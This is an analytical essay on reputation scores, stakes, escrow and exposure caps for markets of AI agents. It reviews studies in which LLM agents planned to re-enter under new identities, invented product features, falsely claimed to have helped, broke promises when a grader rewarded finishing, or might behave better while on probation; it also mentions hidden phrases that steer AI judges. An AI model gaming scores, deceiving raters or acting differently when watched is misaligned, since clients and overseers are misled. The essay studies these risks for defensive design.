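The impatient operator, with a discount factor of 0.8, works honestly until its agent's volume passes 0.4, then cheats. For the patient operator, honest work pays better than cheating at every volume, and the difference grows as the record improves.

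When records change this slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with the record if

*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on one unit of volume forever. In the example, the operator can take ten times its fee, so the dividing line is a discount factor of 0.9. An operator that expects to replace its agent after about five periods is well below it. Growing temptation doesn't always mean that cheating pays, though. The impatient operator is more tempted at a volume of 0.3 than at 0.2, but still does better by staying honest.

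### How much of the record survives a fraud

Gatta and colleagues compare two outcomes after a fraud. The agent may keep its name and receive a bad report, or it may have to start again with a new name and almost no record.

Suppose an agent has a score of 0.9 and a depth of 0.81, and each period's evidence makes up a tenth of both numbers. If it cheats and keeps its name, its score falls to 0.81, but its depth rises slightly because the period's business counts as evidence in the model. The agent keeps 95% of its volume. Under a new name, with a score and depth of 0.01, it would keep about 1%.

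Cheating is therefore more attractive when more of the record survives it. The proof assumes that the surviving record is at least as good as a newcomer's and that the value of future business is fixed. In reality, that value would also change, because an operator whose record survives a fraud can exploit it repeatedly. Gatta and colleagues can't prove that the ranking holds for every agent once they account for this.

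The model also assumes that the market decides whether a cheat has to start again, but in an open registry the operator decides, and will keep the old name or take a new one, whichever is worth more. The operator may even sell the record before anyone complains.

The model's biggest omission is false penalties. In the model, a given level of quality always produces the same feedback and only agents that cheat lose their records, so wiping out records never harms an honest agent.

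False penalties can encourage cheating by making an honest future less valuable. In the example, honest work at full volume is worth 1.00 to the patient operator if no mistakes occur. If there is a 1% chance in each period that a mistake permanently wipes out the agent's record, that value falls to 0.84. If the chance is above about 5%, honest work is worth less than the 0.5 the operator could take by cheating, and even this patient operator becomes more tempted as its record improves.

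### The numerical results

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, for 300 values of the score and 300 of the depth. In their standard case, an operator can take 70% of the volume, earns a 6% fee and pays 0.05 to re-enter. The share of possible records at which cheating was profitable was generally smaller when cheats had to start again than when part of the record survived. More patient operators and larger stakes also generally reduced this share.

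They then looked at records that change by only 0.1% per period, with a discount factor of 0.9. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat grew with the record, and cheating was profitable for some agents. A large enough stake eliminated cheating. Their formula for the slowest-changing records implies that cheating becomes profitable at a volume of about 0.45, and that a stake of about 8% of volume is enough to prevent it.

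That formula becomes less accurate when each period changes the record by 10% or 20%. Temptation can then rise with the record for some agents and fall for others. Gatta and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration and haven't yet fitted the model to data from an agent market.

### How large a stake has to be

A stake is money that an agent locks up in advance and loses if it cheats. Taking it away is called slashing. Let *k* be the stake as a share of volume, and *a* the cost of tying up one unit of money for one period. In the model, a stake removes the immediate gain from cheating at every volume if

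*k* ≥ (*θ* − *f* − *r*/*v*ₘₐₓ) / (1 − *a*),

where *v*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible volume. With a stealable share of 0.5, a fee of 0.05, a re-entry cost of 0.1, a maximum volume of 1 and a capital cost of 0.02, this gives 0.35/0.98. The stake must be about 36% of volume.

Gatta and colleagues suggest this threshold as one way to set the stake, but it can be too high because it ignores future income. In the slow-changing example, a 17% stake is enough to keep even the impatient operator honest, and the patient operator stays honest without a stake.

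The threshold can also be too low because it leaves out the cost of doing the work, which a cheat avoids. If honest work costs 0.03 per period, the stake has to be 39%. The threshold also assumes that every cheat loses its stake. If half of all cheats go undetected and keep their names, the stake has to be 83%.

The stake has to be based on all the business an operator can take before anyone notices the fraud. The extraction service can take $180 in ten minutes of fraud, and 36% of that is about $64. If clients need two weeks to discover that the figures are invented, the stake has to be about $130,000. Checking work sooner may therefore help more than raising the percentage.

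#### Small honest operators

A 36% stake costs an honest operator about 14% of its fee in every period if it pays 2% for capital. A small operator that has to pay 4% loses 29% of its fee. A well-funded cheat can raise the money more cheaply.

A small operator may not need a stake at all. It has less to steal but faces the same re-entry cost, which is enough on its own to cancel the immediate gain from stealing at volumes up to 22% of the maximum. At half the maximum, a stake of 26% is enough. A registry that demands 36% from everyone makes small operators lock up money for very little extra deterrence. It could require a lower rate at low volumes, as long as operators can't avoid the higher rate by splitting their business among cheap new names.

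Stakes can also lower the quality of work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for operators that never cheat, a larger stake never increases the effort they put into quality and may reduce it. The stake makes extra business less profitable, so operators have less reason to earn a higher score. Gatta and colleagues conclude that the stake should be only as large as needed to prevent cheating.

If capital is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because an honest operator has to keep paying for the stake. In the slow-changing case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the stake costs less than the fee brings in. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when it costs more, as it would in the example if capital cost more than 12.5% per period.

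#### Slashed by mistake

A mistaken slash costs an honest agent in the example more than eight periods of gross income. If this happens in 1% of periods, the agent loses about 8% of that income on average, and at 12% it loses all of it. An operator that can't afford a second stake has to close after the first mistaken slash, however good its agent is.

The registry can freeze a disputed stake and slash it only after an independent check and a chance to appeal. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, splits slashed stakes equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. This is safer than paying the accuser, who would profit from false accusations, but whoever controls the treasury still gains from wrongful slashing.

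### Rebuilding on cheap jobs and cheating on dear ones

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), Kerr and Cohen tested how much cheats could profit without a stake at risk. They simulated a market with 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random, and 250 that cheated according to a plan. Buyers always rated sellers truthfully, but only 14 days after each purchase. The table shows a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's.

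| Cheat's method | Beta score | TRAVOS | Trunits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheats at random, half the time | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | 126% | 225% | 35% |
| Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then changes name | 59% | 74% | 101% |
| Always cheats and keeps changing names | 229% | 310% | 292% |
| Several methods under parallel names | 288% | 613% | 578% |

TRAVOS is related to the Beta score. Its buyers rely on their own experience once they have enough of it, which made them slow to react to other buyers' warnings.

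Cheating on large sales is profitable if every report has the same weight. Kerr and Cohen's system, Trunits, counters this by weighting reports by the value of the sale. A seller needs trust units in proportion to the value of each sale, and the market holds them until the buyer reports. The market then returns the units with a few more if the seller was honest, and keeps them if the seller cheated. A seller can't use the same units to secure two sales at once.

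Trunits are stakes that sellers earn rather than buy, so they don't favour rich operators. But an honest seller with steady sales collects more units than it needs, and Kerr and Cohen point out that it can use this surplus for fraud without hurting its normal business. A market could limit the surplus by capping each seller's balance. The scheme also gives newcomers some starting units, so it fails against sellers that keep changing names.

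### Alternating good and bad spells

Operators can also exploit a score by returning to good behaviour after every fraud. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, give the example of a miller who supplies two bakeries. After ten good deliveries of 50 kg, one baker doubles her order. The miller sends 100 kg of bad flour, she goes back to ordering 50 kg, and he starts again. Only one delivery in 11 is bad, but that delivery contains a sixth of the flour.

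The other baker remembers bad deliveries. After the first, she cuts her order to 40 kg and requires twice as many good deliveries before increasing it. She cuts the order further each time the miller cheats, and cancels the contract after five cycles.

In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White prove that an agent can exploit four common kinds of score in this way forever. With the Beta score, an agent needs *T*/(1 − *T*) good jobs for each bad one to keep returning to a score of *T*. That is nine at a score of 0.90 and 19 at 0.95, however often it has cheated before. The operator doesn't need to know the registry's settings.

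If scores fall faster than they rise, an agent needs more good jobs to recover from each fraud, but that number doesn't grow with repeated fraud. Suppose each success closes 5% of the gap between an agent's score and 1, and each failure widens the gap by 43%. The agent needs seven good jobs to recover from each fraud, whether it is the first or the fiftieth.

Salehi-Abari and White's remedy, called AER, increases the penalty and reduces the reward for good work after every failure. With the same starting values and the rate of increase from their simulations, their formulas give:

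| Failure | Good jobs to recover, fixed rule | Good jobs to recover, AER |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 7 | 13 |
| 2nd | 7 | 26 |
| 3rd | 7 | 54 |
| 4th | 7 | 122 |
| 5th | 7 | 302 |

Recovery always remains possible, but no fixed cycle of good and bad work can continue forever.

AER's weakness is that it treats false penalties like deserved ones. Salehi-Abari and White tested it with one cheat and one client, without any false penalties against honest agents. An honest agent needs 122 good jobs to recover from its fourth false penalty, but if a monitor wrongly penalises it in 1% of its jobs, the next penalty arrives after about 100. From then on, the agent usually can't recover before it is penalised again. A registry should therefore increase penalties only for lapses it has checked, and only when they are more frequent than its own error rate would explain.

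### Waiting out decay and resting names

If bad reports fade with time alone, an operator can simply wait out a penalty, as exposed cheats did in the Cairn simulations.

Short memories don't always let sellers get away with cheating. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) studies buyers who remember only a limited period and lack detailed information about what the seller did. In a broad class of markets, a patient seller can still profit from building a good reputation, however short buyers' memories are. Buyers are guaranteed the best possible outcome only if their memories are short enough. A public registry differs from this setting because it shows the exact order of reports.

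A registry can stop operators from waiting out a bad record by letting bad reports fade only while the agent is active. But fading can't depend on the number of new jobs alone, because operators can buy those cheaply. The registry could instead count a day towards the half-life only if the agent completes ten checked jobs for unrelated clients that day. With a 30-day half-life, a bad report would lose half its weight after 30 such days and would not fade while the agent was idle.

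This is hard on honest services that work only occasionally. A service that works ten days each quarter would need three quarters to halve the weight of a complaint. The registry could let it do test extractions instead.

An operator with several names can work without a break. Suppose the operator can cheat under each name for five days, then must leave it idle for 15 while the record recovers. With four names, one is always in use while the other three recover, because the registry doesn't connect them and leaving a name idle costs nothing. Kerr and Cohen found the same advantage for cheaters that ran several methods in parallel, since the unsuccessful accounts lay idle.

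If the registry can identify the operator, keeping a record for the operator as well as the agent would stop this rotation of names. Otherwise, the registry could keep a name's stake locked until the bad reports against that name have faded. At the rates in the earlier example, the locked stakes of three resting names that had each worked at full volume would cost their operator 43% of the working agent's fee. This makes rotating names less profitable, but a very profitable fraud could still cover the cost.

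### Slandering a rival on probation

Harsher penalties for repeat offences also make a recovering agent an easier target. Under AER, a false complaint sets an agent back 13 good jobs if it has no earlier failures, but 122 if it has three. A rival pays about 3 cents in either case, and benefits most when the agent is close to finishing its probation and winning back its clients.

This attack works if a registry lets unchecked complaints trigger its escalating penalties. During probation, the registry should rerun the disputed job before extending restrictions, and give its own tests more weight than clients' ratings. Meanwhile, the accused agent can keep working within its existing limits, so a false complaint doesn't take away its chance to recover.

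*A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) avoids false recommendations more drastically, because its agents don't exchange recommendations. But then honest warnings don't spread either, so a recovering cheat can deceive each client once.

### Stakes, escrow and caps on exposure

A stake lets an agent handle a client's money but makes stealing it expensive. Escrow keeps the payment out of the agent's reach until someone approves the work, and a cap limits how much business clients entrust to the agent at once. In the example, any of the three could remove the immediate gain from cheating:

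| Measure | Amount needed | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 36% of volume | Pays for capital and may lose it by mistake |
| Escrow | 35% of volume | Waits for payment and may lose it by mistake |
| Cap | At most 22% of maximum volume | Turns away the rest of its business |

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need automatic escrow because clients can't sue them. The buyer deposits the payment in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain), which releases it when the seller supplies cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This suits calculations that a program can verify, but a scanned table usually has no such proof, so a person or another agent has to judge it.

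ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for paid jobs, lets an evaluator decide whether to approve the work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that a dishonest evaluator can approve fraudulent work or reject honest work. A seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, or fill the pool of evaluators with identities the seller controls. The survey also describes attackers who get ahead of a pending transaction to insert their own evaluator.

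Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose a settlement layer that relies instead on the seller's own booking or order system to establish whether the seller delivered and how much it owes in refunds. Trusting that system may be reasonable when the seller is a hotel with other customers to lose, but not when it is an anonymous agent. Their design allows for an arbiter to settle challenges and limits what the buyer's agent can spend.

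*Accord* (2026) has jurors put up stakes and vote on disputes. In its worked example, an escrow account holds $2,000 in digital dollars for a freelance web developer. Filing the dispute adds $20 to the pots for fees and bounties. The jurors decide on a refund, and the losing side has 72 hours to appeal. Jurors who voted with the final ruling share the fees and the stakes taken from those who didn't.

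Someone could win a dispute by bribing the jurors or acquiring most of the stake, so *Accord* is safe only for disputes worth less than the cheaper of these would cost. Escrow for larger contracts needs a bigger pool of jurors or has to release the money in stages.

Caps need neither a judge nor capital from the seller. They also limit the damage an operator can do by cheating just before it leaves the market, when its reputation no longer matters to it. But a cap on each identity is useless if new identities are free, so AgentValve limits the total flow of money to all of an operator's identities. A cap that stays low prevents honest agents from growing, so it should rise as an agent completes checked work of similar value.

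Which measure is practical will often depend on the size of the job. A client with a $3,000 contract can afford a $20 dispute. A client that paid 3 cents for a bad table could buy 666 more for $20, so it is better off limiting what it spends on any one service before checking the results.

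## How AI agents themselves respond to being scored

Stakes, escrow and lost customers all cost the operator money. The agent itself owns nothing and may not remember previous jobs, so a low score may not deter it. A score can still change an agent's behaviour in three ways. The operator can replace or retrain an agent that scores badly. Someone can tell the agent its score so that it takes the score into account. Or a developer can train a model on ratings so that it learns to do whatever earns good ones.

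Replacing agents can increase cooperation even if the agents never learn that they have scores. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. Without extra rules, every model defected. The researchers then added rules that support cooperation, such as reputation, and simulated populations in which the highest-earning models became more common. Cooperation increased. Operators could have a similar effect on a market by dropping unprofitable models.

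Operators who select for a high score don't necessarily get better work. Suppose an operator tries 20 versions of an agent, all of which get 95% of their tables right, and collects 100 reports on each. There is a 53% chance that at least one version scores 99% or more by luck. If the versions also differ in how well they please raters, the operator may keep the most pleasing one without intending to.

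### Agents that can see one another's reputations

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a decision about whether to join an energy-saving programme, and an investment with a partner who could break an agreement to share the proceeds. With the researchers' system, RepuNet, each agent described and scored its partners and itself, passed on gossip, and used these reputations to choose future partners. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end.

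| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations clearly mattered more than gossip. But agents learned from them both whom to avoid and how others saw their own conduct, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from agents protecting their own reputations.

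In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed one of the usual reasons to cooperate by ensuring that no two agents met more than once. In each round, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to help another, and each then took the opposite role with a new partner. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In some runs, the recipient also posted a public comment on the other agent's behaviour.

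| Model | Cooperation without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, helped only when a good reputation could benefit them, as the theory predicts. If an agent gives up 1 unit to help and gains 2 when helped, reputation can sustain cooperation as long as income in the next round is worth at least half as much as income now. When the agents knew in advance which round would be the last, cooperation no longer made sense in theory, and the reasoning models mostly stopped helping even with gossip, while some of the other models kept helping.

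An agent that exists for one job is always in its last round, so its own reputation gives it no reason to behave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* found the same weakness in GPT-4o sellers. Asked about their plans in a market that relied on ratings alone, all of them intended to exploit the end of the game, 63% planned to return under a new identity, and 43% planned to exploit the early rounds before any ratings appeared. The questions may have suggested some of these plans, but sellers also did re-enter the market and sell fakes.

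Adding a stake that a deceived buyer could claim reduced fakes from about 13% of sales to 3%. The size of this effect is uncertain. When sellers could message one another and were under financial pressure, they sold far fewer fakes even with ratings alone.

In *CoopEval*, models cooperated most when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on conduct, or delegate their decisions to a mediator with published rules. They cooperated less when they relied on reputation. Models that kept cooperating with regular partners did so far less when their partners kept changing, even though they could see each new partner's history.

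#### When the gossip is false

Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that helped no one, praised each other and made false complaints about the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared public comments with their own experience. A bank's agent that buys from a service only once has no experience of its own to compare with the comments.

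The form of the reports also affected cooperation. When agents could post only a 1 or a 0 and weren't told which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when the meaning was agreed, several models cooperated less than they did with written comments. Raters using ERC-8004's free-text tags face a similar problem.

### What an agent does when its own rating falls

In these games, agents mostly reacted to other agents' reputations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested more directly whether a bad rating makes an agent behave better. AI merchants wrote listings for real products from brand catalogues. Each merchant saw only some of its product's features, along with its rivals' listings, which gave it an incentive to invent others. Merchants told to be honest still invented 63% to 80% of the features they added.

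The researchers then let complaints lower a merchant's star rating and its sales. The merchant could see its rating, but a lower rating alone barely changed how much it made up.

Merchants invented fewer features when a short reminder, sent only after their rating fell, told them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider anything that might have hurt them. The reminder didn't mention honesty. When merchants kept it in memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, by 34 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 17 points in GPT-4.1 mini. A neutral reminder at the same moments had almost no effect. Without memory, merchants went back to inventing features as soon as their ratings recovered.

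Explaining the rule in advance did much less. When the prompt included a warning in every round that inventing features would lead to a lower rating and fewer sales, merchants often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still invented. An agent's statement that it cares about its score is therefore weak evidence that it will behave accordingly.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in small open models. Several reasoning models became better at returning cooperation after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds. Models may not connect a current choice with later payoffs unless prompted. A registry could send a reminder with each drop in score, but the operator controls what the agent reads, and an operator who profits from the inventions has no reason to pass the reminder on.

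Yang and colleagues' penalty also protects honest agents by ignoring complaints up to slightly more than the rate that satisfied customers would produce by mistake. It penalises only the excess, and does so more heavily for highly rated sellers because buyers in the model scrutinise them less. In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 89% to 96% under the other penalties. Merchants told to exploit the allowance misjudged it and invented too much, so their ratings collapsed. But the registry has to know the normal rate of mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if enough sellers are nearly honest.

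### Pursuing the score instead of good work

If an agent cares about its score, it may look for easier ways to raise it than doing good work. The best evidence that models can learn this comes from training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's answers.

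The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late version of o3, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the copies learned about the grader affected the later version much more.

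It is an inference that agents would treat customers' ratings like a training grader, since the two are different and released models do get safety training. The inference is more plausible if a developer trains on those ratings, because they are then the grader. The 9% figure is encouraging in one respect, since a model that follows the grader may behave honestly when the grader rewards honesty. A registry would have to make sure that its score rewards honesty.

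The evidence for particular tactics is uneven:

- **Choosing easy jobs.** None of these experiments shows an agent doing this to protect its score. It is an inference from the fact that easy jobs produce fewer complaints, and it requires an operator that lets the agent refuse work.
- **Pressing raters for good marks.** This is also an inference, but AI is certainly persuasive enough. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the fundraisers by 6.6p.
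- **Trading praise.** Agents have done this in experiments, but only because researchers told them to, as with Zhu and colleagues' attackers.
- **Hiding failures.** Researchers have observed this in a game. When Zhu and colleagues let agents report on their own conduct, some weaker models refused to help and then claimed that they had helped. The stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth.

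The effect on donations had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues tested it again about four and a half months later. That would help a registry little, because a rating given in the first minute stays on the record after the rater's enthusiasm has faded. In the same researchers' political conversations, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Asking raters whether an agent had misled them would therefore detect little deception. Few agents would hold a ten-minute conversation over a 3-cent sale, but one might after a $3,000 contract. A registry could forbid agents from contacting human raters between delivery and rating, except to fix a fault.

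In Ren and colleagues' experiment, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off the rest. Tests for praise-trading, which can mistake honest partners for colluders, might also flag these cooperative agents for this.

### Why a clean probation proves less

An agent that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better during the test. A reputation score is meant to have a similar effect, because it deters misconduct only if agents behave better when they know their conduct counts. An agent with a good record may therefore behave worse than that record suggests when nobody is checking.

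Models may notice that they are being tested without being told. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it would recognise a registry's probation.

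Even a modest ability to recognise probation would make a clean result much less informative. Suppose half of the agents on probation have been repaired and never cheat, while the rest still cheat on 20% of jobs. If none can tell they are on probation, an unrepaired agent has about a 1% chance of completing 20 checked jobs without cheating, so only about 1% of the agents that pass will be unrepaired.

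If 30% of the unrepaired agents recognise the probation and behave well throughout, about 24% of the agents that pass will be unrepaired. Extending the probation to 200 jobs lowers this only to 23%, because agents that recognise the probation will pass however long it lasts.

A registry should therefore keep checking a random sample of ordinary jobs after probation ends and compare the results with those from probation. A large drop is a warning even if the later results would be acceptable on their own.

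Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. The experiments in this section have the same problem, since an agent that reads about its star rating in a simulated shop might respond in the same way.

### AI agents as raters

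Agents write ratings as well as receive them, so their judgement also affects scores, and text can easily sway that judgement. Yang and colleagues showed four AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. With a single invented feature, Gemma 3 27B chose the padded listing 80% of the time, and the other three models chose it at least 95% of the time. These choices aren't unreasonable, because a buyer can't know before delivery that a feature is false. But an agent that rates a service from its description, or from a sample it hasn't checked, would reward the same padding.

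Chard and colleagues note that short phrases hidden in a text can steer an AI judge. They had a Gemma model rate 14,966 comments by agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and it flagged 18 attempts to give instructions to the reader. That is about one comment in 800, not counting any attempts the model missed. Wherever possible, ratings should rest on results that software can check, such as whether the figures in a table add up.

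AI raters also differ in how strict they are. In Ren and colleagues' energy-saving experiment, about 90% of the agents' gossip was positive, though much of this praise may have been deserved, since 85% of agents were taking part by the end. Zhu and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they separated comments about agents that helped from comments about agents that didn't. Reasoning models mostly criticised agents that refused to help, while the other models mostly commented neutrally. An agent could therefore improve its score just by serving clients that run on more lenient models.

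Raters may even disagree about what counts as good conduct, such as whether it is wrong to refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that models apply different norms when they judge others, and that this affects how much cooperation survives. This is another reason to ask raters how many figures were wrong rather than for a general opinion.

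A model might also give higher ratings to work by agents that run on the same model, for instance because it rates their style more highly. None of these experiments measured this bias, so its size in an agent market is unknown. A registry could test for it by having several models rate the same tables, which contain known errors, without showing which model produced each table.

Shared errors are a danger even if no rater is biased. If a model misreads a certain kind of scanned table, every rater running on it may wrongly report the same honest service. When the errors of *n* raters all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

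*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent raters. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. Cairn's formula would give 100 fresh, full-weight reports a confidence of 0.97, although two independent reports would get only 0.40.

A registry could group reports by the rater's model and limit how much each group can raise confidence in a score. But operators can misstate which model a rater runs on, and honest clients that run on a popular model would lose influence. A better design would keep their reports at full weight for ordinary scoring and require a check by a different model, or by a person, before a cluster of similar complaints leads to a serious penalty.
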